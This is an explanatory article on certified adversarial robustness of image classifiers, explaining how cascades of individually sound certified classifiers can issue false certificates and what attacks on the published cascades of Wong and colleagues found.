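# Why cascades of robust classifiers can lose their guarantees

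## Robustness certificates and cascades

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for a particular input and every other input within a stated distance of it. Researchers began to compute these proofs because neural networks can change their answer when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice. A cascade tries several classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every classifier in it issues only true certificates. For some years before that, cascades had looked like an easy way to extend the guarantee to more inputs, and the published figures had seemed to support this.

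Nearly all of this work concerns images, and most of it uses three public datasets: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

### Small changes to an image

Many trained networks will predict a different class if an image is changed in a particular way that is invisible on a screen. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Two research groups discovered this problem independently in 2013 and 2014, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). Random noise of the same size rarely changes the prediction, so an attacker has to search for a change that does, but the search takes little computation.

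One remedy is to train the network on altered images, which makes it harder to fool but provides no guarantee. To measure its robustness, researchers must attack it and count the failures, and the count holds only for the attacks tried. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks until somebody publishes a stronger or better-tuned one. A certificate prevents this for the inputs it covers, because it guarantees that no change up to a stated size will alter the network's classification, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has thought of yet.

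The size of a change to an image is commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 lets every value in the picture move by two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255, about 0.141, instead limits the combined change. An attacker can move one value by 36 steps, or move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about two-thirds of a step each. A result for one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

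The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. A classifier F is locally robust at x if it assigns the same label to every input in that ball, that is, if F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

### What a certifier outputs

A certifier is a program that tries to prove local robustness at a given input. Some certifiers compute a radius within which the proof holds, and one then compares that radius with ε. In either case, the result for a fixed ε is a yes or a no, called the certificate. A classifier with a certifier therefore returns both a label and a certificate.

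A yes from the certifier means only that the network's label stays the same throughout the ε-ball. If the network labels a picture of a truck "ship" everywhere in the ball, the certifier is right to answer yes even though the label is wrong. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, which no current method has.

A certifier is sound if it never returns yes at an input where local robustness fails. Mangal and colleagues require this at every possible input, not only those in a test set. They also note that a certifier is unsound if it returns yes at an input x labelled "ship" when a neighbour x′ inside the ball is labelled "truck", even if it returns no at x′. The yes at x is a false certificate because it means that every neighbour has the same label as x, whether or not the neighbour is certified.

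When a sound certifier answers no, it has only failed to prove robustness, and the classifier may still be robust at that input. A verifier is called complete if it finds a counterexample whenever robustness fails. Complete verifiers exist for networks of ReLU units (units that output max(v, 0) for an input v), but the verification problem is NP-complete, so the running time can become too long in practice as the network grows. The certifiers that people use on networks large enough to be of interest are therefore incomplete, and they leave some robust inputs uncertified.

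Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies. Empirical robust accuracy (ERA) is the share that it still labels correctly after a given attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because an incomplete certifier fails to certify some robust inputs and an imperfect attack fails to find some adversarial examples. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats CRA as a lower bound and ERA as an upper bound.

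The gap between the bounds can be wide. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the best single network in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) had a CRA of about 22 per cent. At the time, the best empirically trained network kept 47 per cent accuracy under the strongest known attacks. Comparing the bounds can also reveal a faulty certifier. If a system's ERA is below its CRA on the same test inputs and at the same ε, at least one of the certificates is false.

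### Three kinds of certifier

The certificate that requires the least computation takes one pass through the network and a division. A network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score; the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most L·d. In the ℓ2 norm, the gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L·d, so the label cannot change within a radius of margin / (√2·L). Suppose the two highest scores are 3.1 for "ship" and 2.6 for "truck", and L is 1. The margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.354, so the label is certified for perturbations of size up to ε = 0.141. With the same scores and L = 5, the radius drops to 0.071 and the label is no longer certified at that ε. A large margin alone therefore does not guarantee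 robustness. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a single CIFAR-10 picture, where an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 that vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is 1, typically with orthogonal weight matrices. Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate inflates the radius and makes the certifier unsound. The usual numerical method for finding a layer's constant carries this risk, since it approaches the true value from below. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also make a certifier unsound. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a published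 certifier certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test digits as robust at ε = 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

Another kind of certifier passes the whole ε-ball through the network, layer by layer. For ℓ∞ changes, it starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value x, computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer can take, and so on to the output. If the winning score minus each rival score stays above zero in the worst case, it certifies the input. Plain intervals are fast to compute but loose, because they discard the relations between units. If two units both copy the same pixel value, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up with depth. Linear bounds avoid much of it by tracking how each unit depends on the input.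 Wong and colleagues approximate only the ReLU units whose lower bound l is negative and whose upper bound u is positive, replacing the graph of max(v, 0) with the triangle that encloses it, whose upper edge has slope u/(u − l). The resulting worst-case bound takes little enough compute to serve as a training objective, so one can train a network to be easy to certify.

Randomized smoothing leaves the inside of the network alone. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any base classifier into a new one by majority vote: add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, record the label that the base classifier gives, repeat many times, and return the most frequent label. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class under this noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The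 winner then stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 length is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64; with 0.99 and 0.01 it rises to about 1.16. Brau and colleagues point out that this is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Once we apply Φ⁻¹ to the vote shares, each of them changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network looks like.

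Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly, so in practice one estimates them from samples, with confidence 1 − α, and abstains when the samples are inconclusive. A smoothing certificate can therefore be wrong by chance. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), the rate of such errors is usually below 0.1 per cent, and each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. The base classifier must also handle noisy images. One can train it on them or put a denoiser in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guarantee remains valid when the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier.

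### The natural input and the received input

The natural input x is the unaltered picture. The received input z is the picture that reaches the classifier after any tampering. It lies in the ε-ball around x, and equals x if there was no tampering.

Benchmarks compute robustness certificates at natural test images. If an image x is certified, every input z within distance ε of x gets the same label as x, so an attacker can't change the label by sending z instead. A deployed system receives z without x, so it can only compute the certificate at z. This also works for a single classifier with a sound certifier. Distance is symmetric, so x lies within ε of z, and if z is certified, it has the same label that x would have had.

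The certificate at a natural picture x does not determine the certificate at a perturbed picture z, or vice versa. With ε = 0.141, the margin certifier certifies a natural picture whose certified radius is 0.20. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.141 towards the decision boundary can reduce the radius to about 0.06, so the perturbed picture is not certified. The label stays the same, so a single classifier loses only the certificate. A natural picture with a radius of 0.10 is not certified, but moving it away from the boundary can make it certified. Local robustness keeps the label fixed across the ball but not the certificate, so a system that uses certificates to decide which classifier answers is vulnerable to these changes.

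### The cascade of Wong and colleagues

A cascade consists of N stages, each a classifier F_j with its own certifier, all for the same norm and the same ε. Given an input z, the system runs the stages in order until a certifier returns yes at z, then returns that stage's label with the yes. If no certifier returns yes, the system uses a fallback. In the definition of Mangal and colleagues, it returns the last stage's label, F_N(z), with a no. In the original procedure of Wong and colleagues, it returns "no certificate", which amounts to abstention.

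Wong and colleagues proposed cascades in 2018 to get around a problem in training. To make a network certifiable, they penalised it for a bad worst-case bound, but the penalty also acted as a regulariser, pushing the weights to be small. In a two-layer network the regularising term is ε‖W₁D₁W₂‖₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D₁ is a diagonal matrix that represents the ReLU units. Many weights and whole filters went to exactly zero, leaving much of the network's capacity unused. Their measurements fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, a network with 62,464 hidden units had a robust error (100 per cent minus CRA) of 46.59 per cent, and a residual network with 107,496 hidden units had 46.11 per cent. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the large network did worse than the small one.

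If one large network cannot use its full capacity, several networks in sequence might do better. Wong and colleagues trained the first stage on all the training examples, removed those it could certify, trained the second stage on the remainder, and so on, so that each later stage could specialise in the examples still uncertified. In their two-dimensional illustration, the first stage certifies three of the points, and a second stage then easily certifies the rest. Mangal and colleagues stress that the scheme is also practical because it uses only the label and certificate from each stage, so one can chain classifiers with entirely different certifiers without needing access to their internals.

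The results looked good. The table shows some of them as percentages of test inputs. Standard error is the error rate on natural inputs, without an attack.

| Data, norm and ε | Network | Single: robust error | Single: standard error | Cascade: robust error as claimed | Cascade: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | small | 4.99 | 1.37 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | small | 43.10 | 14.87 | 33.64 | 33.64 |
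| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | small | 56.32 | 13.11 | 25.34 | 20.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | residual | 46.11 | 31.72 | 36.41 | 35.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | residual | 78.22 | 71.33 | 70.95 | 70.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | residual | 48.04 | 38.80 | 41.44 | 41.28 |

A robust error of 36.41 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255 was striking, because the best figure proven earlier was 80 per cent. Cascading lowered the claimed robust error in every comparison that Wong and colleagues published, and cut it by more than half for MNIST under ℓ2 changes. It usually raised the standard error. They had expected this, because a cascade tends to bring the robust and standard errors closer together, and in the small ℓ∞ cascades the two reported figures are identical. The standard error fell slightly only at 8/255, where the single networks already mislabelled more than 70 per cent of natural pictures.

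The single-network columns are still valid. The cascade's robust errors were calculated by counting an input as safe whenever any stage certifies it. Mangal and colleagues proved that this inference is invalid, so those figures can no longer be read as guarantees.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Single networks now exceed the CRA claimed for cascades. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the best cascade of Wong and colleagues had a nominal CRA of 58.6 per cent. At the same radius, Hu and colleagues reach 73.2 per cent, with 85.0 per cent accuracy on natural images, using a single network with 256 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. With 512 million parameters and extra training images from an image generator, CRA rises to 81.7 per cent and natural accuracy to 92.7 per cent. At three times the radius, 108/255, the larger network's CRA falls to 55.8 per cent.

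Certification remains much harder on ImageNet, where Hu and colleagues certify 41.2 per cent of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4 per cent at a radius of 1. They trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each radius. The previous Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 14.2 per cent at a radius of 1.

Smoothing can do better at the larger radius, though its guarantee is probabilistic. In 2022, Horváth and colleagues smoothed a ResNet50, a network of ordinary size, and certified 42.2 per cent of ImageNet test images at ℓ2 ε = 1, with 57.2 per cent accuracy on natural images. Hedayatnia and colleagues have since claimed a new best result for ℓ2 changes on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, also with smoothing. The comparison with Lipschitz networks is slightly uneven because, as Hu and colleagues note, smoothing takes so much computation that most such evaluations have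 used at most 1,000 test images.

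## How sound certificates combine into a false one

A cascade's label can change within the ε-ball around an input x even when the stage that labels x has a valid certificate there. The certificate covers only that stage's label, and at a neighbour of x the cascade may return the label of a different stage. Cascades looked safe because the label they return at x comes from a certified stage, which seemed to imply that the cascade's label holds throughout the ball. Mangal and colleagues proved that cascades can fail in this way, and two classifiers that take a single number as input are enough to show how.

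### The theorem

To state the result in general terms, Mangal and colleagues define an ensembler as a rule that takes N classifiers, each with its own certifier, and produces one classifier with one certifier. Cascading is such a rule, and so is taking a vote. An ensembler has query access if it can compute its output at x from nothing more than the labels and certificates that the stages return at x. It does not see their weights or scores, and it does not run them at other inputs. Write F_j(x) for the label of stage j and c_j(x) for its certificate, numbering the stages from 0 as the paper does. Query access then means that one function G gives the ensemble's output at every input x:

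output(x) = G( (F₀(x), c₀(x)), …, (F_{N−1}(x), c_{N−1}(x)) ).

The cascade fits this definition. Its G returns the first pair that contains a yes, or the last pair if none does.

An ensembler preserves soundness if the ensemble is sound for every choice of sound stages. A single set of sound stages whose cascade issues a false certificate is therefore enough to show that cascading does not preserve soundness. Other cascades can still be sound. For instance, a cascade of identical copies of one sound classifier behaves exactly like that classifier, so it is sound too.

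Theorem 2.8 of the paper states that the cascading rule does not preserve soundness. The proof uses two stages and two inputs, x and x′, at most ε apart:

1. At x, stage 0 returns no. Stage 1 returns the label y with a yes.
2. The cascade therefore skips stage 0 and returns y with a yes.
3. At x′, stage 0 returns a different label y′ with a yes. Stage 1 returns y with a no.
4. The cascade therefore stops at stage 0 and returns y′ with a yes.
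5. Since x′ lies in the ε-ball around x and has a different label, the cascade's yes at x is a false certificate.

Sound stages can behave like this. Stage 0 certifies its output at x′, so it must give y′ everywhere within ε of x′, including at x. This is consistent with line 1, which specifies stage 0's certificate at x but not its label. Stage 1 certifies its output at x, so it must give y at x′, and it does. Stage 1's failure to certify at x′ doesn't matter, because the cascade has already stopped at stage 0.

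Adding more stages after these two does not restore soundness, because the cascade never reaches the added stages at x or x′. The rule therefore fails for every length above one. The failure comes from how a cascade picks the stage that answers, not from query access, since other rules with query access preserve soundness. A trivial example is a rule that always returns stage 0's pair and ignores the rest, and a less trivial one is the weighted vote that Mangal and colleagues propose as a replacement.

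### What the certificate at x leaves open

Suppose that stage j answers at x with label y, and its certifier returns yes. Because the certifier is sound, F_j(x′) = y at every x′ in the ε-ball around x, so the cascade's label is also y wherever in the ball stage j answers. An earlier stage can answer at x′ only if its certificate changes from no at x to yes at x′. A later stage can answer at x′ only if stage j's certificate changes from yes to no.

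The cascade's certificate can fail in exactly two ways. A perturbation can cause an earlier stage to answer instead, or it can cause the certified stage to lose its certificate, so that a later stage answers. If stage 0 issued the certificate, only the second failure is possible, because no stage precedes it. If the last stage issued it, only the first is possible, because the last stage still answers as the fallback when it loses its certificate, and its label is still y.

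The counterexample in the proof is a takeover, but it defines the stages at only two inputs. The illustrative examples below define them at the other inputs too, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Inputs are points on the number line, the labels are A and B, and ε = 1, so the ball around x runs from x − 1 to x + 1. The certifiers are exact, meaning they return yes wherever the stage is locally robust and no everywhere else.

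### An earlier stage takes over

Let stage 0 give A below 0.5 and B from there on. Let stage 1 give A below 3 and B from there on.

For the input 1, the ball runs from 0 to 2. Stage 0 changes its label at 0.5, inside the ball, so it returns B without a certificate. Stage 1 gives A throughout the ball, so it returns A with a certificate, and the cascade certifies A.

At 1.6, the ball runs from 0.6 to 2.6. The point 0.5 now lies outside it, so stage 0 returns B with a yes, and the cascade certifies B. The two inputs are only 0.6 apart, so both certificates are false. (Moving stage 1's boundary from 3 to 2.5 would make it return no at 1.6, and the example would then match the proof line by line.)

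The table gives the output for the whole number line. Each range includes its lower end.

| Input | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | A, yes | A, yes | A, yes |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | A or B, no | A, yes | A, yes |
| 1.5 to 2 | B, yes | A, yes | B, yes |
| 2 to 4 | B, yes | A or B, no | B, yes |
| 4 and above | B, yes | B, yes | B, yes |

The cascade returns yes at every point on the line, even though it uses both labels. No sound certifier could do that, because it must return no within ε of any point where the classifier changes its label. Each stage returns no in such a band around its own boundary, but the cascade returns yes there because the other stage does. The cascade changes its label at 1.5, so all its certificates from 0.5 up to 2.5 are false.

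In half of that stretch, between 1.5 and 2.5, stage 0 answers, and its certificates would be true for the whole system if there were no stage 1. Adding stage 1 makes them false because inputs just below 1.5 now get the label A instead of B. A later stage can therefore make an earlier stage's certificates false even at inputs where the later stage never runs.

In this example, stage 0 already gives the label B at the natural input 1. The same holds for any attack that makes an earlier stage take over with a different label. Suppose the cascade labels the natural input x as y, but at x′ an earlier stage i outputs a yes with a different label y′. Since x lies within ε of x′, stage i's certificate at x′ also covers x, so soundness forces F_i(x) = y′. Stage i therefore had the wrong label before the attack, and the cascade did not use it only because it came with a no. The attack only needs to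 change that no to a yes.

Mangal and colleagues use the same reasoning to save work in their attack on cascades. If a stage other than the last predicts y at x, they do not try to make that stage determine the cascade's output, because a sound stage that predicts y at x cannot certify any other label within ε of x.

### The certified stage lets go

Now let stage 0 give A below 2 and B from there on, and let stage 1 give B everywhere.

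At 0.5, the ball runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Stage 0 gives A throughout the ball, so it returns A with a yes, and the cascade certifies A. At 1.4, the ball runs from 0.4 to 2.4 and contains the boundary at 2, so stage 0 returns A with a no. The cascade moves on to stage 1, which returns B with a yes everywhere, and the cascade certifies B. The two inputs are 0.9 apart, so each lies in the other's ball. Since the cascade gives them different labels, both of its certificates are again false.

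Stage 0's certificate at 0.5 guaranteed that stage 0 would label 1.4 A, and it does. The cascade discarded that label because stage 0's certifier did not certify it at 1.4. Over the whole line, the cascade outputs A below 1 and B from 1 on, so it has moved stage 0's boundary from 2 to 1, the point where stage 0's certifier first fails to certify. Every certificate the cascade issues from 0 up to 2 is false.

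The same pair is a takeover if 1.4 is the natural input and 0.5 is the received one, because stage 1 certifies B at 1.4 and the earlier stage 0 certifies A at 0.5. Whenever the cascade certifies its answer at both inputs, swapping the natural and received inputs turns one kind of failure into the other.

Letting go also has a form with no mirror image, in which no stage certifies the received input and the fallback answers. For example, if stage 0 is unchanged but stage 1 gives A below 1 and B from 1 upward, both stages give A at 0.5, and stage 0 certifies it. At 1.4, both boundaries lie inside the ball, so neither stage certifies its label and the cascade returns stage 1's label, B. The cascade's certificate at 0.5 is therefore false, even though both stages labelled that input A. A takeover requires the stages to disagree at the natural input, but this failure does not, because an uncertified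 label at 1.4 doesn't constrain the label at 0.5. Mangal and colleagues therefore always keep the last stage in their list of targets.

This last form depends on the choice of fallback. In the original procedure of Wong and colleagues, the cascade would abstain at 1.4, so the attacker would have blocked an answer but not obtained a different one. Abstention would not change the main examples, because in both of them some stage returns a yes at every input.

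### Nobody certifies the certificate

A certifier labels each input yes or no, so we can treat c_j as a classifier with its own decision boundary. The cascade uses this classifier to decide which stage answers. A certificate from stage j proves only that F_j is constant on the ε-ball, and no part of the cascade checks whether c_j is constant there too.

Training cannot remove this boundary. If a stage returns yes at one input and no at another, its outcome must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and near that point an arbitrarily small change to the input flips it. Only a stage that returns the same outcome everywhere has no such boundary. If a stage always returns yes, later stages are never used, and if it always returns no, it can contribute at most a fallback label. A cascade is therefore useful only when its stages certify some inputs and not others, and an attacker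 can flip the outcomes of such stages by slightly changing inputs near their boundaries.

*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows on trained networks that attackers can force state-of-the-art certifiable defences to reject inputs they would otherwise have classified correctly. A classifier used alone then gives no answer, but a cascade passes the input to another stage, which may label it differently.

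If a stage gives one label everywhere within 2ε of x, it is robust at radius ε at every x′ within ε of x, so an exact certifier accepts every such x′. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) requires robustness at this doubled radius in its own cascade. This keeps the stage from abstaining on a perturbed input, but an earlier stage could still certify x′ with a different label. To rule that out, the earlier stages must also give the same label at x.

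### Are the examples contrived?

The theorem shows that sound stages are not enough to guarantee a sound cascade. A particular trained cascade might still be sound, and an example with boundaries placed by hand on a number line gives little evidence about networks trained on photographs.

However, the examples require only that the stages give different labels at some input and certify different inputs. Any two imperfect classifiers are likely to disagree somewhere, and certifying different inputs is the purpose of a cascade. The training method of Wong and colleagues makes the problem worse, because each later stage trains only on the examples that the earlier ones failed to certify. Training does not directly constrain the labels that the later stage gives to other examples, including those near the edge of an earlier stage's certified region.

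Real cascades may also have stages much like the one that always answers B. In the conference version of their paper, Mangal and colleagues hypothesize that later stages trained in this way are often close to constant functions that are very robust but rarely right. This would help explain why their attack succeeds so often, but they did not test it directly. If they are right, an attacker who wants to change the cascade's answer mostly needs to make the early stages lose their certificates, as in the move from 0.5 to 1.4.

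The same fault occurs in two dimensions. Mangal and colleagues plot three stages that each sort points in the plane into three classes. Within each stage, every certified point lies at least ε from the other classes, but in the cascade they form, some certified points of one class lie less than ε from another class.

The attack also found false certificates on image classifiers, most often in cascades trained stage by stage. When Mangal and colleagues instead trained three stages independently on all the data, so that the stages differed only through the randomness of training, false certificates became much rarer but still occurred in most settings, at rates of up to 9.05 per cent. A certificate is meant to guarantee robustness for a particular image, and a low rate measured with one attack on one test set does not show whether that image is an exception.

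### Would better certifiers help?

Single certifiers also have faults, and people have found ways to fix them. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe an error in an existing Lipschitz-based certifier, which certified an input as robust whenever all its class scores were equal. Equal scores mean a margin of zero, so the certifier should not certify the input at any positive ε. Someone who knows the network's weights can use gradient descent to find an input that makes all the scores zero, and the faulty certifier will then certify it at any ε. Tobler and colleagues confirmed this on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). Their remedy is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that lets one prove that a program meets its specification.

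Rounding errors are another such fault. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that exploits them to find adversarial examples inside the certified radius. The search succeeded in more than half of the attempts on random linear classifiers and in 15 per cent of those on an MNIST network. If the certificates were correct, no attempt would succeed. These figures are for the easier version of the attack, in which the length of the alteration has to be less than the radius only as the computer calculates it, with rounding. The paper's defence is to round every interval outwards, so that the errors can only shrink the certified region.

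Repairs of this kind make a certifier sound, or closer to sound, but the theorem already assumes that every certifier is sound, so its conclusion still holds. Making the certifiers more complete doesn't help either. The certifiers in the number-line example are already exact, and no certifier can return more true certificates than an exact one.

Improving a certifier can introduce the fault. A stage 0 certifier that always returns no is sound, because it never certifies anything. With this certifier, the cascade in the takeover example always uses stage 1, and all its certificates are true. Replacing stage 0's certifier with an exact one creates the false certificates between 0.5 and 2.5. The same happens in the other example, where the cascade would always answer B if stage 0's certifier always returned no.

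### Is a certificate at the received input enough?

For a single classifier with a sound certifier, a certificate at the received input z is enough, but for a cascade it may not be. Such a certificate is usually read as a guarantee that the image is not an adversarial example within the stated norm bound (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020).

This reading is wrong for a cascade. Suppose the natural input is 1 in the takeover example and an attacker sends 1.6. The system returns B with a yes, so the user concludes that the unaltered input would also have received B, when it would have received A. The cascade returns a yes at both inputs, so rejecting every uncertified answer would not have caught the attack.

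The certificate at z proves that the stage which answered at z would give the same label at x. Blum and colleagues prove a lemma of this form for classifiers that answer only when their label is constant over every natural input that z could have come from. If such a classifier gives a label at z, it gives the same label at the actual natural input. But the lemma only relates one classifier's labels at the two inputs. The cascade may have used a different stage at x, and the certificate at z gives no information about that stage's label.

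The attack also differs from the one Ghiasi and colleagues devised to defeat certificates. They altered pictures by more than the certified bound, but in ways a person would not notice, so that the network mislabelled the altered picture and certified the wrong label. Those certificates were true, since they covered only the ball around the altered picture, and the original lay outside it. The attack on the cascade keeps the alteration within ε and produces a false certificate.

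The cascade can fail even a user who only wants the correct label and does not care whether the cascade would have given the same answer at x. Suppose A is the correct label at 1. Stage 0 gives the wrong label there, but the cascade does not return it because stage 0 has no certificate. By sending 1.6, the attacker gets stage 0 to certify the wrong label. The certificate at z would protect the user only if each stage were right at the natural inputs it cannot certify. The CRA published for a cascade does not measure this. At a natural input, it counts the label of the first stage with a certificate and ignores the labels of earlier stages, which an attacker can get the cascade to return.

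## What tests on trained cascades found

Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained and put online, and found false certificates in all of them. On MNIST with ℓ∞ changes, more than four in five of the certificates they tested were false. On CIFAR-10, the share ranged from just under 3 per cent to just under 18 per cent.

### The cascades

The tests covered fifteen cascades, eight for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10, with two to seven stages each. All the stages in a cascade had the same architecture and used the linear-bound certifier of Wong and colleagues. The ℓ∞ radii were 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 radii were 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10, which Wong and colleagues had chosen to give the ℓ2 balls about the same volume as the ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 and 2/255.

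The best-known cascade, made of residual networks, has a claimed robust error of 36.41 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The public repository contains only one of its stages, so Mangal and colleagues left it out of their test, along with the residual cascade for 8/255. As a result, nobody has measured how many of these two cascades' certificates are false.

The claimed CRA of the released networks also differs somewhat from the published figure. For the large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Mangal and colleagues obtained 64.87 per cent, but the robust error in the original paper implies 61.16 per cent.

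### What the attack searches for

The attack starts from a natural test image x that the cascade labels y, and searches the ε-ball around x for an image where the cascade's output comes from a different stage and has another label. It targets every stage whose label at x already differs from y, and always targets the last stage. For each target, Mangal and colleagues search for a change to x that makes every earlier stage lose its certificate while the target stage gains one. The cascade uses the last stage's label even without a certificate, so when that stage is the target, its label only has to differ from y.

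Mangal and colleagues search with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step moves the image slightly in the direction that most improves the objective, then pulls it back if it has left the ball. The objective uses the class scores as a substitute for the certifier's own bounds, which would be the natural choice but take a lot of computation to evaluate at every step. To help a stage gain a certificate, they raise its score for the label they want. To make a stage lose one, they push its scores towards equality, because an input with a small margin tends to lie near a decision boundary.

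On one MNIST cascade, a batch of 32 images took 4.34 minutes with the certifier's bounds and 0.06 minutes with the substitute. At those rates, a test set of 10,000 images would take most of a day with the bounds and about twenty minutes with the substitute. The substitute is somewhat less effective, lowering that cascade's ERA to 7.67 per cent, compared with 4.93 per cent for the certifier's bounds. All the main results use the substitute.

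### Results

The table shows results for four of the fifteen cascades. False certificates are a percentage of the test images that the cascade labels correctly and certifies, and the other columns are percentages of the whole test set. "Exact" means that Wong and colleagues trained the network on the exact worst-case bound instead of a randomized estimate of it.

| Data, norm and ε | Network | Stages | Cascade: claimed CRA | False certificates | Cascade: ERA | Best single stage: CRA |
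|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | small, exact | 6 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 | 95.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | large | 4 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 | 52.65 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | large | 6 | 74.50 | 51.95 | 35.81 | 43.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | large | 6 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 | 50.26 |

In the top row, the cascade labels and certifies 9,633 of the 10,000 test digits correctly, but the attack changes the label of about 8,500 of those. The best stage on its own guarantees a robust accuracy of 95.54 per cent. Compared with that stage, the cascade's claimed CRA is 0.79 points higher, but its true robust accuracy is at least 84 points lower.

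The other MNIST cascades for ℓ∞ changes did about as badly, with false-certificate rates of 82 to 89 per cent and an ERA between 7.67 and 17.51 per cent. For ℓ2 changes, the false-certificate rates on MNIST were 41 to 52 per cent. On CIFAR-10, they were 10 to 18 per cent for ℓ∞ and 2.7 to 3.6 per cent for ℓ2.

These figures are for cascades that use the last stage as the fallback. If the cascades had abstained instead, some of the successful attacks would only have prevented an answer, but Mangal and colleagues do not report how many.

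### Is a cascade worse than its best stage?

A cascade's ERA is lower than the CRA of its best single stage in seven of the fifteen cascades that Mangal and colleagues report, all of them for MNIST. In one of those seven, the gap is 0.06 points, or about six images. The ERA is higher in the remaining MNIST cascade and in all seven for CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues write in their introduction that the ERA is "almost always lower", which these figures don't support. Elsewhere in the paper they say "often", which is closer.

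Where the cascade's ERA, an upper bound on its robustness, is below the best stage's lower bound, the cascade is certainly less robust than that stage.

The other eight comparisons don't show whether the cascade or the single stage is more robust, because they compare an upper bound for the cascade with a lower bound for the stage. For the large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, for example, the best stage's true robust accuracy is between 52.65 per cent, its CRA, and 67.70 per cent, its accuracy on natural images. The cascade's is at most 58.15 per cent, its ERA. The cascade's certificates give no lower bound, because any of them might be false, so either system could be more robust. Mangal and colleagues did not report an attack on the single stages, which would have narrowed the range for the best stage. A stronger attack on the cascade would have to change its label on about 550 more test images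 to push its ERA below 52.65 per cent.

There are two reasons to think that a stronger attack would find more false certificates. On MNIST, the certifier's own bounds already exposed more than the attack did. The attack's steps may also have been too small in one of the six settings. In the other five, 100 steps add up to between two and four times the permitted distance, so the search can cross the whole ball of permitted changes. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes, the listed step is 0.0003, the same as for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. If each step has that length, as is usual, 100 steps cover 0.03, about a fifth of the permitted 0.141. The attack found the fewest false certificates in these cascades, possibly because it didn't search most of the ball.

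*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that the standard gradient attack also overstates the robustness of ensembles that choose among their member networks at random. It presents another attack that succeeds in cases where the standard one fails. This result doesn't carry over directly to cascades, but it is a good reason to distrust a high ERA.

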